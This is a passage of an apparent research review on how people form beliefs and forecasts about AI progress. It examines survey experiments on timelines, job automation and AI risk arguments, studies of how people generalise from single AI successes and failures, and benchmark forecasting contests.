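The published averages imply that the 484 people who chose growth of 1% or 25% averaged roughly 4.3 whether the question was about humans or chimpanzees, if the two groups were about equal in size. So people who expected fast growth were no less willing than the others to agree with the statement about humans. They were more willing to agree with the one about chimpanzees, which accounts for almost all of the difference between the groups.

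Motivated reasoning could produce this pattern if people followed their assumptions about growth to their logical conclusion only when that conclusion didn't threaten them. Other explanations are also possible.

### Reasons to doubt the calculation

A participant might think that computers are improving by 50% a year now but that this rate will not last 50 years. The survey asked only for the current rate, but its calculation assumed that the rate would stay the same, which no participant had agreed to.

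There are serious arguments for expecting growth to slow. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) treats AI capability as the product of a base model and the reasoning that developers train into it. It argues that much of the recent growth came from adding reasoning, that this growth may soon level off, and that exponential progress will end unless new breakthroughs replace it. *Position*, the 2026 conference paper that fits an S-curve to METR's data, places the curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, in the past.

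The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* treats one such preprint as a case of "exponential blindness" and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the trend the same day. METR's later measurements are also evidence against an early slowdown. But a person can expect the trend to last another two years and still doubt that it will last 50, which would mean about 167 doublings at METR's recent pace.

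Doubt about lasting growth may explain why agreement was only weak in both groups. It doesn't easily explain why the groups differed, because the growth question and the 50-year period were the same for everyone.

The gap could have come from the starting points people chose. Someone who believed that computers were already a million times more intelligent than chimpanzees would have found it easy to accept a statement about an even larger lead. Probably fewer people thought that computers were already ahead of humans. If so, the two groups were rating different kinds of statement, and some of the gap would have appeared even if nobody minded being overtaken. Meikle could have checked this by comparing only people who chose the same starting point and growth rate, but the dissertation reports no such analysis.

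Other participants may have doubted that intelligence can be multiplied. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the emergence of conceptual understanding was a step from zero to one, which can't be repeated. Someone who agrees could accept that a computer might be vastly more intelligent than a chimpanzee and still find "600,000 times more intelligent than humans" meaningless. That person would answer as Meikle predicted, but not because they were resisting an unpleasant conclusion. Meikle concedes that participants may not have placed humans, chimpanzees and computers on the same scale.

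The dissertation often treats computing speed and intelligence as if they grew together. For example, it argues that a self-driving car 34% as capable as a human driver is only one tripling away from matching one. That is true, but the tripling comes quickly only if driving ability itself grows exponentially, which faster chips do not guarantee. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls only slowly as compute grows. People can therefore accept that computing power doubles every two years and reasonably deny that intelligence does.

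### Tests of motivated reasoning

In the fifth study, 639 people rated four predictions in a neutral, positive or negative version. One neutral prediction was that by 2060 computers and robots would be able to do most tasks that people can do today. The positive version added that this would free people to pursue their passions, and the negative version that it would cause mass unemployment. Before rating each prediction, participants wrote a paragraph about how they would feel if it came true.

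Average agreement was 4.16 for the neutral versions, 4.15 for the positive ones and 3.66 for the negative ones. People may have resisted the bad news, as Meikle argues, but some of the negative versions were also harder to believe. For example, one prediction was that by 2040 only self-driving cars would be on the road. The positive version added that people could sleep or watch films on the way, which follows almost automatically. The negative version added that people would no longer be allowed to drive, which would require a change in the law.

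The last study asked whether people resist bad news more when growth is faster. Meikle randomly assigned 909 people to read that computers would either help with or replace people in 50,000 of America's 125 million jobs by 2018. They then read that this number would rise each year by 50,000 jobs, by 10% or by 50%. They rated a statement that computers would help with, or replace people in, essentially all jobs by 4516, 2101 or 2055, dates that were supposed to follow from the growth rates. The 2055 date appears to be a mistake, because at 50% a year the total would pass 125 million by 2038.

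People agreed more with the statements that AI would help people with every job and bring prosperity than with those that it would replace them and bring poverty (4.09 against 3.48). They agreed less with the 2055 date than with 4516 (3.63 against 3.99). If dislike of the outcome had made it harder for people to accept fast growth, the gap between help and replacement should have widened as growth sped up. Meikle found no significant widening, though the sample may have been too small to detect it. The differences in agreement by outcome and date have simpler explanations. Helping people with every job is a weaker claim than replacing them, and a prediction is more likely to come true within 2,500 years than within 37.

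A cleaner test would give people evidence that has a correct interpretation, then check whether those who dislike that interpretation misread the evidence more often. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, did this in two preregistered experiments in Germany. They asked people to interpret simple statistics on how well AI performed at issuing parking permits, driving cars or predicting whether prisoners would reoffend. People's feelings about AI biased their reading of the evidence in all three areas, while their views on how strictly the state should regulate AI biased it only in some cases.

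These results support Meikle's general idea better than the dissertation's own studies do, although they concern AI's present performance rather than forecasts. They also suggest that the bias could lead people who dislike AI to misread a chart of rapid progress, and enthusiasts to misread one that shows a slowdown.

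## Telling the public that human-level AI may come soon

Meikle asked people to judge conclusions that followed from their own assumptions about AI's growth. A simpler test is to tell people when experts expect human-level AI, then ask what they expect themselves. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon (University of California, Merced) and Baobao Zhang (Syracuse University) ran this test on 2,440 American adults. They published the results in The Journal of Politics as *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). This seems to be the closest any published experiment has come to testing whether news of fast AI progress changes forecasts, although participants read about a date rather than seeing a chart.

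### Three dates for transformative AI

Menon and Zhang randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read a short text about experts who predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Each group's text gave a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060) for the arrival of such "transformative AI". The fourth group was a control and read no date.

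Participants then estimated when automation would take over their own job and other people's jobs, and rated their confidence in those estimates. They also rated how much they worried about job losses and how strongly they supported policies such as universal basic income, job retraining and limits on automation.

The design drew on construal level theory, which deals with how people's sense of distance in time affects their judgements of risk. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry above the control group's level, although the people who read 2026 should have worried most if closer threats feel more real. The three dates combined also raised worry modestly, but support for the policies did not change.

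One finding is close to evidence that learning about a trend changes people's forecasts. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), people who read about the rapid development of large language models and other generative AI expected automation somewhat sooner. The university's account does not include the size of this shift or whether Menon and Zhang planned the comparison in advance, and the abstract of their article omits the finding.

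None of the four groups read only about rapid development, so that description was probably part of the vignettes. If so, the people who read it also read a date, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. UC Merced also reports that shorter timelines did not meaningfully change people's predictions of when job losses would occur. The experiment is weak evidence that learning about AI progress shortens people's timelines.

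The size of the sample gives a rough idea of how small an effect the experiment could have detected. Four equal groups would have had 610 people each. The standard error of the difference between one date and the control group would then be:

√(1/610 + 1/610) ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

For a single date, the experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.16 standard deviations, which is 2.8 times the standard error. Combining the three dates into one group of 1,830 people lowers the detectable effect to about 0.13. A small rise in worry could therefore be statistically significant for the dates combined but not for 2026 or 2030 alone. Part of that rise could also be an experimenter demand effect, since the bounds that de Quidt and colleagues found for such effects averaged 0.13 standard deviations.

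### Why expectations changed so little

The dates in the vignettes, 2026 and 2060, were 34 years apart. With learning rates of 0.2 to 0.4, which are common in economic studies, people who read 2060 should have given estimates about 7 to 14 years later than people who read 2026. If the standard deviation of answers was 30 years, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of five years. So participants probably gave the dates much less weight than people usually give economic information, or did not think the dates had much to do with when jobs would disappear.

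Some participants may already have expected human-level AI soon. In a 2023 survey by Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), the median American adult expected it within five years and artificial general intelligence within two. Many researchers use the two terms to mean much the same thing, so respondents may not have had a settled idea of either. In a pilot study that predates ChatGPT, described in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the median American already gave a 44% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and 62% by 2037, which was more optimistic than AI experts' forecasts.

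The 2026 and 2030 dates could have had little effect because people already expected human-level AI around then. Someone who expected it in 2028 and had a learning rate of 0.3 would move their estimate by only about seven months after reading either date. But reading 2060 would make the same person's estimate almost ten years later, so prior beliefs alone can't explain why that date didn't change expectations more.

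Participants may also have distrusted the experts. UC Merced suggests that 2060 raised worry because it seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. In March 2024, the year 2026 was less than three years away, and someone who found that date absurd might have dismissed the whole vignette. This is plausible, but Menon and Zhang did not test how credible people found the forecasts. The 2060 result could also be due to chance. The other two dates may have raised worry by almost as much and just missed statistical significance, and participants given an imminent date did not differ significantly in worry from those given a distant one.

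The same claim might seem more believable today, because the best models' time horizons have since grown from minutes to hours. The public in at least one other country is now gloomy about AI's effect on jobs. Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* reports a King's College London survey in which 57% of the British public expected AI to cause widespread unemployment.

Reading a short text is also a weak way to learn about AI. In surveys of workers by Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, people who used AI for more hours a week were more afraid of losing their jobs. The fear was concentrated among those who used it for core parts of their job, such as programming, rather than for drafting text. Hartley and colleagues think workers learn which work AI can replace by using it themselves. But the workers weren't assigned to use AI, so those whose jobs suit it may both use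 it more and have better reasons to worry.

The most important limitation is that Menon and Zhang asked only about jobs, so their experiment could have missed a real change in AI timelines. A nurse could become convinced that human-level AI will arrive in 2030 and still expect to keep working until 2050, because hospitals are slow to change and patients prefer human nurses. Experts also disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' economic forecasts differed mainly because of this disagreement, rather than because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

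Policy preferences are an even less direct measure of people's forecasts of AI progress. In three earlier experiments by Zhang, raising awareness of workplace automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019). Menon and Zhang's similar result in 2024 is weak evidence of whether their participants believed the dates.

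### Information that did change people's views

Two months after Menon and Zhang's survey, another experiment did change how many jobs people expected AI to replace. Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, collected 4,144 responses from full-time employees aged 20 to 59 in the United States and Japan. They told one random group that a well-known study estimated that generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs, and another group that the figure was 47%. A third group read unrelated facts about astronomy, but the analysis excludes it. Before and after reading, everyone estimated what share of jobs generative AI would replace within one, five and ten years.

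In both countries, people revised their estimates after reading the figures, and Aoki and colleagues consider these revisions consistent with Bayesian updating. The two figures are 33 percentage points apart, so a learning rate of 0.3 would produce a difference of about 10 points between the groups.

Aoki and colleagues' task was easier than Menon and Zhang's. Participants read a percentage of jobs and then estimated a percentage of jobs, so they could apply the information directly. They could also have moved their answer towards the number they had read without thinking much about AI. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, participants read when transformative AI would arrive and then had to work out when it would take over particular jobs. Aoki and colleagues could also measure how much each person's estimate changed, because they knew the person's first estimate, whereas Menon and Zhang asked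 for estimates only after the vignette.

Both figures were unreliable because they came from estimates of how many jobs were exposed to automation, not how many AI will replace. Aoki and colleagues chose "replaced" because they thought respondents would interpret "exposed" in different ways. The 47% also matches a 2017 estimate by Frey and Osborne, from before ChatGPT, although participants read that it was about generative AI. People can evidently update their beliefs based on a number without knowing whether it is right, so a misleading AI chart could also change their forecasts.

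The new beliefs had different effects in the two countries. In Japan, people who came to expect more job replacement also expected higher inflation and became more willing to use generative AI at work. In the United States, people whose beliefs shifted this way expected weaker demand for labour in the short term but did not become more willing to use or learn the technology.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that also changed policy preferences. The experiment surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Each person was randomly assigned to a control group or to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI, written as a speech by a fictitious politician. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows how much each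 statement changed that share and the share who mentioned job losses when explaining their view.

| Statement | Change in support for intervention | Change in mentions of job losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points |

These shifts are small enough that Menon and Zhang could have missed them. The largest change in support for intervention, 6.7 points, is about 0.14 standard deviations, slightly less than their experiment could reliably detect for a single date. Their null result on policy is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

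But the speeches contained more than a forecast of what AI might do to jobs. In the pessimistic one, a politician also promised policies to protect workers. Some readers may simply have repeated the argument they had just read. Battiston and colleagues also offered participants real petitions on Change.org. Reading the optimistic or balanced speech made people about 3 points less willing to sign one, even though the balanced speech had increased support for intervention.

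Most people already had opinions about AI's effect on jobs but knew little about how it works. In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce employment, while only 24% knew that large language models work by prediction. Many may never have seen evidence of how fast AI is improving, even if they already expected job losses. They could learn something about AI's capabilities from a chart without becoming more worried.

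Anelli and colleagues gave workers more personal information by showing them videos of language models doing the most frequent core task in their own occupation. According to Battiston and colleagues, the videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. These are again attitudes to policy rather than forecasts of AI.

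### Arguments that AI is dangerous

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The poll had four rounds with about 570 Americans, some 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, will cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. They then read one of 11 arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave their estimate again. The question was about danger, so someone could become more worried without expecting AI to arrive any sooner.

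In the first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Many of those who lowered it had called the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

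The counterarguments probably caused much of the difference. If people who changed their minds were equally likely to move up or down, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur about once in 80 times. But AI Impacts compared separate rounds rather than randomly assigning who saw counterarguments, so other differences between the rounds could have contributed. The small rise in the main round is less certain. In a group of 500, roughly 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 15 times.

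An experiment with AI charts could run into the same problem. Researchers who show a steep trend may want to add caveats about why it might stop, such as a shortage of data or money. Those caveats could lengthen people's timelines even if the chart alone would have shortened them. Comparing people who saw both with people who saw neither would then measure only the combined effect. A better design would randomly assign people to see only the chart, only the caveats, both, or neither.

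One of the 11 arguments was a control. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, though only two others did worse at raising estimates. Participants' ratings were evidently a poor guide to whether an argument had changed their minds. Similarly, people who call an AI chart impressive may not have changed their forecasts.

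The way participants entered their estimates also affected the results. People who used a slider changed their answers more often, in both directions, than people who typed a number or chose a range. AI Impacts suggests that some of these changes may have been accidental, because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place. People who chose from ranges also gave lower initial estimates, perhaps because buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

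The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. A reader commenting on the results suggested that many participants found the experts' figure reassuring. The argument mentioned experts who gave human extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%, but participants' estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. Someone who started at 24% and moved 30% of the way toward the experts' 5% would drop to about 18%.

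Only about 45 of the roughly 500 people read each of the 11 arguments, so the ranking is very uncertain. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy". Still, the suggested explanation applies equally well to AI timelines. A forecast meant to alarm people about how soon AI will arrive may lengthen the timelines of those who expected it sooner.

### Registered trials

Among newly registered experiments on what people believe about AI, the most likely to be relevant is *Anticipating AI: Beliefs About Technological Progress and Learning Decisions* (Fossett, 2026), from Johns Hopkins University, Harvard Business School and Northwestern University. The registry entry lists the intervention as running from July 2025 to September 2026, with software randomly assigning participants to groups. The entry leaves out the treatments, outcomes and sample size so that participants can't learn about them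 before the study ends.

The subtitle suggests that the experiment tests whether expectations of AI progress affect what people decide to learn, but it doesn't show whether participants see a scaling trend or forecast AI's abilities. No results appear to be public yet. The team registered the trial in February 2026, almost seven months after the listed start date, so the registration date alone doesn't show that the researchers chose their outcome measures before collecting any data.

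Other registered trials describe more of their design but measure other things. Betai and Chen (2025), in *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, planned to survey 3,500 to 4,000 online workers and freelancers, mostly in low- and middle-income countries. Participants would read one of six short modules, on subjects such as privacy, job losses or how to use AI, or join a control group. The main outcomes are policy views and willingness to use AI, learn new skills and share data, so the study would not show whether a module changed when participants expected AI to improve.

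*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) is a registered trial on whether economic literacy affects people's views about AI. Its outcomes include expectations about the labour market and the wider economy, but the intervention is hidden in the registry entry. In *AI Adoption, Manager Beliefs, and Hiring Intentions* (Dominski, 2025), managers read a short information module and then answer questions about adopting AI and hiring staff. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) describes a related experiment with 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. None of these descriptions mentions showing participants a chart of AI progress.

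Suitable questions about AI's abilities already exist. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public and experts when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median answer of 2037 for the public and 2030 for the experts. The institute also asked what the best model's 80% time horizon, the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, would be at the end of 2026. The medians were close, at 3 hours for the public and 3.4 for the experts. The best time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began in April.

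The public's two answers are hard to reconcile. Growth from 1.5 hours in April to 3 in December is one doubling in about eight months. If that rate continued, the horizon would reach eight hours around the end of 2027. Even if it grew by only 1.5 hours every eight months, it would get there in 2029, eight years before the public's median date. Some people may have expected progress to slow sharply, and the two medians may not come from the same people. But the gap could also mean that many people make a reasonable forecast for the next few months but don't extend it to later years. Showing the METR chart to a random half of respondents before asking both questions would test whether the chart helps them extend it.

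## What people infer from single AI successes and failures

Most people have probably never seen METR's chart. They learn about AI from individual answers, such as when a chatbot fixes their spreadsheet or misreads their question. Several experiments have tested what people conclude from such episodes. These experiments measured beliefs about how well AI performs now, not forecasts, but they suggest how a single answer could compete with a trend in shaping someone's views.

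### Human projection

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose that people judge AI much as they would judge a person, assuming that tasks humans find hard are also hard for AI. They call this *human projection*.

People who can do a hard task can usually do easier ones too. A pupil who can't add 27 and 56 will almost certainly fail at algebra, while one who fails at algebra may still be able to add. Failing an easy task is therefore strong evidence of low ability, and succeeding at a hard one is strong evidence of high ability. AI doesn't necessarily follow this pattern. ChatGPT passed a business-school exam but miscounted the letter r in "strawberry".

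Suppose someone thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. They expect a strong AI to get 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and a weak AI to get 80% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones right. They then see the AI answer one question and use Bayes' rule to update their estimate of whether it is strong or weak.

| What the person sees | Chance that the AI is strong | Chance that it gets another hard question right |
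| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
| A wrong answer to an easy question | 9% | 24% |
| A wrong answer to a hard question | 33% | 33% |
| A right answer to an easy question | 55% | 42% |
| A right answer to a hard question | 75% | 50% |

Seeing the AI fail the easy question lowers the person's expectations by 16 points, and seeing it fail the hard question lowers them by 7. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that questions hard for people are also hard for AI. If a question's difficulty for people is unrelated to whether the AI gets it right, both failures should lower expectations equally.

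### The mathematics experiment

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether AI tends to fail the questions that people find hard. They used 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for school pupils, and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. In August 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% for people. It failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, so human difficulty did not predict its mistakes.

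Next, 911 participants made predictions about ChatGPT, and 222 made predictions about a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried ten questions and gave the percentage chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had answered each one correctly. Participants earned 5 cents for each question they answered correctly and could earn 10 cents for each prediction.

People gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of correctly answering the questions that humans find easiest and 65% for the hardest, but its actual accuracy was about 82% regardless of difficulty. For every 10-point rise in the share of adults who got a question wrong, people lowered their estimate by about 3 points for ChatGPT and almost 7 points for a person. So they expected questions that are harder for humans to be harder for ChatGPT too, but to a lesser degree. Dreyfuss and Raux think the drop was smaller for ChatGPT partly because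 people believe machines are better at mathematics in general.

In the next part, which paid up to 30 cents, participants predicted ChatGPT's performance on one hard question, saw its real answer to a different question, and predicted again. The easy and hard questions they might see it fail were 68 points apart in human difficulty, and failing the easy one lowered expectations by an estimated 5 points more than failing the hard one. The easy and hard questions they might see it answer correctly were 80 points apart, and success on the hard one raised expectations by an estimated 13 points more than success on the easy one. An impressive success may therefore mislead people at least as much as an embarrassing failure. But because participants were predicting a hard question, success on another hard question may also have seemed more relevant.

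ChatGPT 3.5 is now an old model, and school mathematics covers a narrow range of difficulty. AI does fail more often on METR's software tasks when they take people longer, so human projection would often be a reasonable guide there. Dreyfuss and Raux do not call human projection a bias, because someone who knows little about AI may have no better clue than how a person would do.

### Learning from many answers

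Seeing more answers helps, but people still generalise too broadly. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either an AI or a randomly chosen person, and saw whether their choice had succeeded. The AI got 66% right on both easy and hard problems. People got 78% of the easy ones right and 23% of the hard ones, so it was best to use the AI only for the hard ones.

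Half the participants, chosen at random, worked with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo and typing effect, and the rest with a "black box". At the end, 34% of the Morgan group chose the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55% chose the best plan, compared with 73% in the black-box group. Most people had evidently learned the pattern, and a less human-like presentation seemed to help. An earlier sample of 309 people showed the same fall in choosing the AI for both kinds of problem but no increase in choosing the best plan, so that increase is less certain.

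Dreyfuss and Raux also worked out what would happen in theory as AI improved. People who judged how hard a task was for AI by how hard it was for humans would adopt AI too late and then use it for too much, including tasks that humans still did better. Steady improvement could look to them like a long wait followed by a sudden leap.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that people's opinions of an AI also carry over between unrelated tasks. In the study, 240 people worked with a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. If someone's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, they started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Some carry-over is reasonable for a person who doesn't know how the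 abilities are related.

Within each task, people revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. Ordinary failures therefore tended to change beliefs too little. A single failure probably has to be striking to outweigh a long record.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), people valued an AI tool less after seeing it make more errors, but the drop was smaller than the errors warranted. The study's 577 American participants saw ten attempts by the tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool had succeeded as often for them as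 in the demonstration, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so bids fell by 6 cents when the value fell by 20.

Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones, although they did lower people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them. Before bidding, participants saw a summary with the tool's overall error rate, which may have drawn their attention away from which diagrams it got wrong. If so, giving people a plain success rate could reduce human projection.

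### A chatbot for parents

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to one of a set of answers that people have already checked. When it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a question the user didn't ask.

The researchers found pairs of real failures that parents rated as equally useless, but in each pair one misunderstanding was more human than the other. For example, when users asked which brand of car seat to buy, one answer explained where to install a car seat and another discussed brands of baby food. The researchers then showed 905 current or prospective parents three useful answers followed by two failures, randomizing which kind of failure each person saw.

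Both kinds of failure lowered people's estimates of how often Dewey answers correctly, but the stranger failures lowered them 80% more. Participants could then choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Dewey was the choice of 39% of those who had seen the stranger failures, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, only about 6 people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second used it.

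Two odd answers changed people's behaviour even though everyone had just seen three good ones. The failures always came last, so the experiment can't show whether a few more good answers afterwards would have reversed the change.

### Whether using AI corrects people's estimates

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people overestimated how much time AI would save them on short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a thank-you message. In the study, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take, and 1,001 people, some of whom had also made predictions, did them either alone or with GPT-4o. People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task. The actual saving was 7.5 seconds, which could have been due to chance. On the easier versions, people with AI were 10 seconds slower, and writing the prompt took up much of their time.

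Yu and colleagues then randomly assigned 592 people to start with two tasks using AI, two tasks alone, or a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They also agreed less strongly that the tasks were faster to do without AI. The tasks were in fact faster without it, so a few minutes of use had made people's beliefs less accurate.

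This evidence comes from one short session, and the researchers measured agreement with a statement rather than an estimate in seconds. Participants might also have been justifying the choice they had just made. But more experience with AI doesn't clearly make people's judgments more accurate. In a related study of 1,237 people, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), frequent AI users were as far off as everyone else about how much time AI saved.

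Professionals can also misjudge how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers did 246 programming tasks, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still thought it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

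That slowdown finding is out of date. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because many developers who relied on AI declined to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Someone who had always believed that AI saved 20% would by then have been roughly right, but would have missed the improvement.

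Users don't always overestimate AI. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in which developers finished a task 56% faster but guessed they had saved about 35%. However, the confidence interval for the true saving was 21% to 89%, so their guess may have been accurate.

### From present performance to forecasts

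A low opinion of today's AI need not lead to a long timeline, because on METR's recent trend, halving the current time horizon delays each milestone by only about 3.6 months. A conspicuous failure would greatly change someone's forecast only if it changed their view of the trend.

Human projection is one way that could happen. A person who sees a model miscount letters may conclude that it has little general ability, and then dismiss its rising benchmark scores as a trick. The failure is also easy to remember, and Graeber and colleagues found that stories fade from memory more slowly than statistics. This is a hypothesis, and there is some evidence against it. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, by Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, reports an April 2023 experiment in which some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot and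 the rest did not. The conversation did not change participants' broader feelings about AI.

People learn little about how fast AI is improving from using it themselves. Using one model shows them its current ability, but they need to compare at least two to estimate a rate of improvement. Even people who switch models see only a small, noisy sample. Suppose an older model succeeds at 70% of someone's tasks and a newer one at 80%. If the person gives each model ten tasks, there is about a 40% chance that the newer one will do no better.

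A more capable model can seem worse than a less capable one. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people generalise from a model's right and wrong answers. They found that when the stakes are high, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose to give them, because people misjudge where those models will succeed. Comparing models on the same tasks avoids this problem, but few people do this in ordinary use.

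To test whether a single failure outweighs a trend, researchers could show each participant one real AI answer: a failure on a task people find easy, a failure on a hard task, or a success on a hard task. A random half would also see the METR chart. Before and after seeing this material, everyone would estimate how well AI performs now and when it will reliably complete eight-hour software tasks. If easy failures lengthened timelines more than hard ones did, human projection, the tendency to assume AI finds the same tasks hard as people do, would extend to forecasts. The study would need about 1,600 people for each kind of answer to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. It would need about four times as many to have the same chance of detecting that the chart reduced the difference by 0.1 standard deviations.

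*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that an information treatment improved people's recall or calibration of an AI's accuracy but did not meaningfully change how they updated their beliefs overall. Changes in people's forecasts would therefore be a better test of the effect of a chart of AI scaling trends than their memory of it.

A separate experiment could test how hands-on use affects forecasts. One randomly assigned group would do the same set of tasks with each of three models from different years, labelled with their release dates. Another would spend the same amount of time with only the newest model. Both groups would then predict how many of the tasks the next model would complete, and would be paid for accuracy after it came out.

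## Forecasting contests where entrants saw past scores

Several contests have rewarded people for accurate forecasts of AI. Entrants could look up past scores and take their time, so the results show how well people forecast AI progress when they have that information and a reason to try. But no organiser randomly withheld past scores from some entrants, so the results don't show how much seeing the scores helped.

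### Steinhardt's 2021 contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people took part on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes over the four years, or about $20 per person for each question. The table shows the crowd's forecasts for June 2022, made about ten months ahead.

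| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | High-school competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

When the forecasts were made, the best score on MATH was about 7%, and a model called UnifiedQA had scored about 49% on MMLU. Forecasters expected gains of about 6 percentage points on MATH and 8 on MMLU, but the actual gains were about 43 and 19. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals.

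Entrants forecasting MATH scores had a past score but hardly a trend, because the benchmark was only a few months old. In a comment on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), one entrant recalled that Hypermind's charts marked the current scores, and suspected that this had lowered uninformed forecasters' answers. The early evidence on scaling also suggested slow progress, since MATH's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and expected substantial progress to require better algorithms.

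They were largely right about the effect of model size. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model. Its largest version did only 7 points better than one about a ninth of its size, according to Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022). Having the model solve each problem many times and taking the most common answer added almost 17 points. Someone who knew the scaling trend in 2021 could reasonably have forecast a low score and still been badly wrong, because the trend did not include new methods.

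Google published Minerva's score on the day the forecasts came due. If they had come due a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, because the previous record was about 7%.

But the longer-range forecasts were also too low. The Hypermind crowd expected a score of about 52% on MATH by mid-2025, and AI had almost reached that three years early. By January 2025 the best score was 94.8%, the figure that settled Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Small prizes don't fully explain the low forecasts. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, and it gave only about a 25% chance that MATH scores would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

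### One forecast worked by hand

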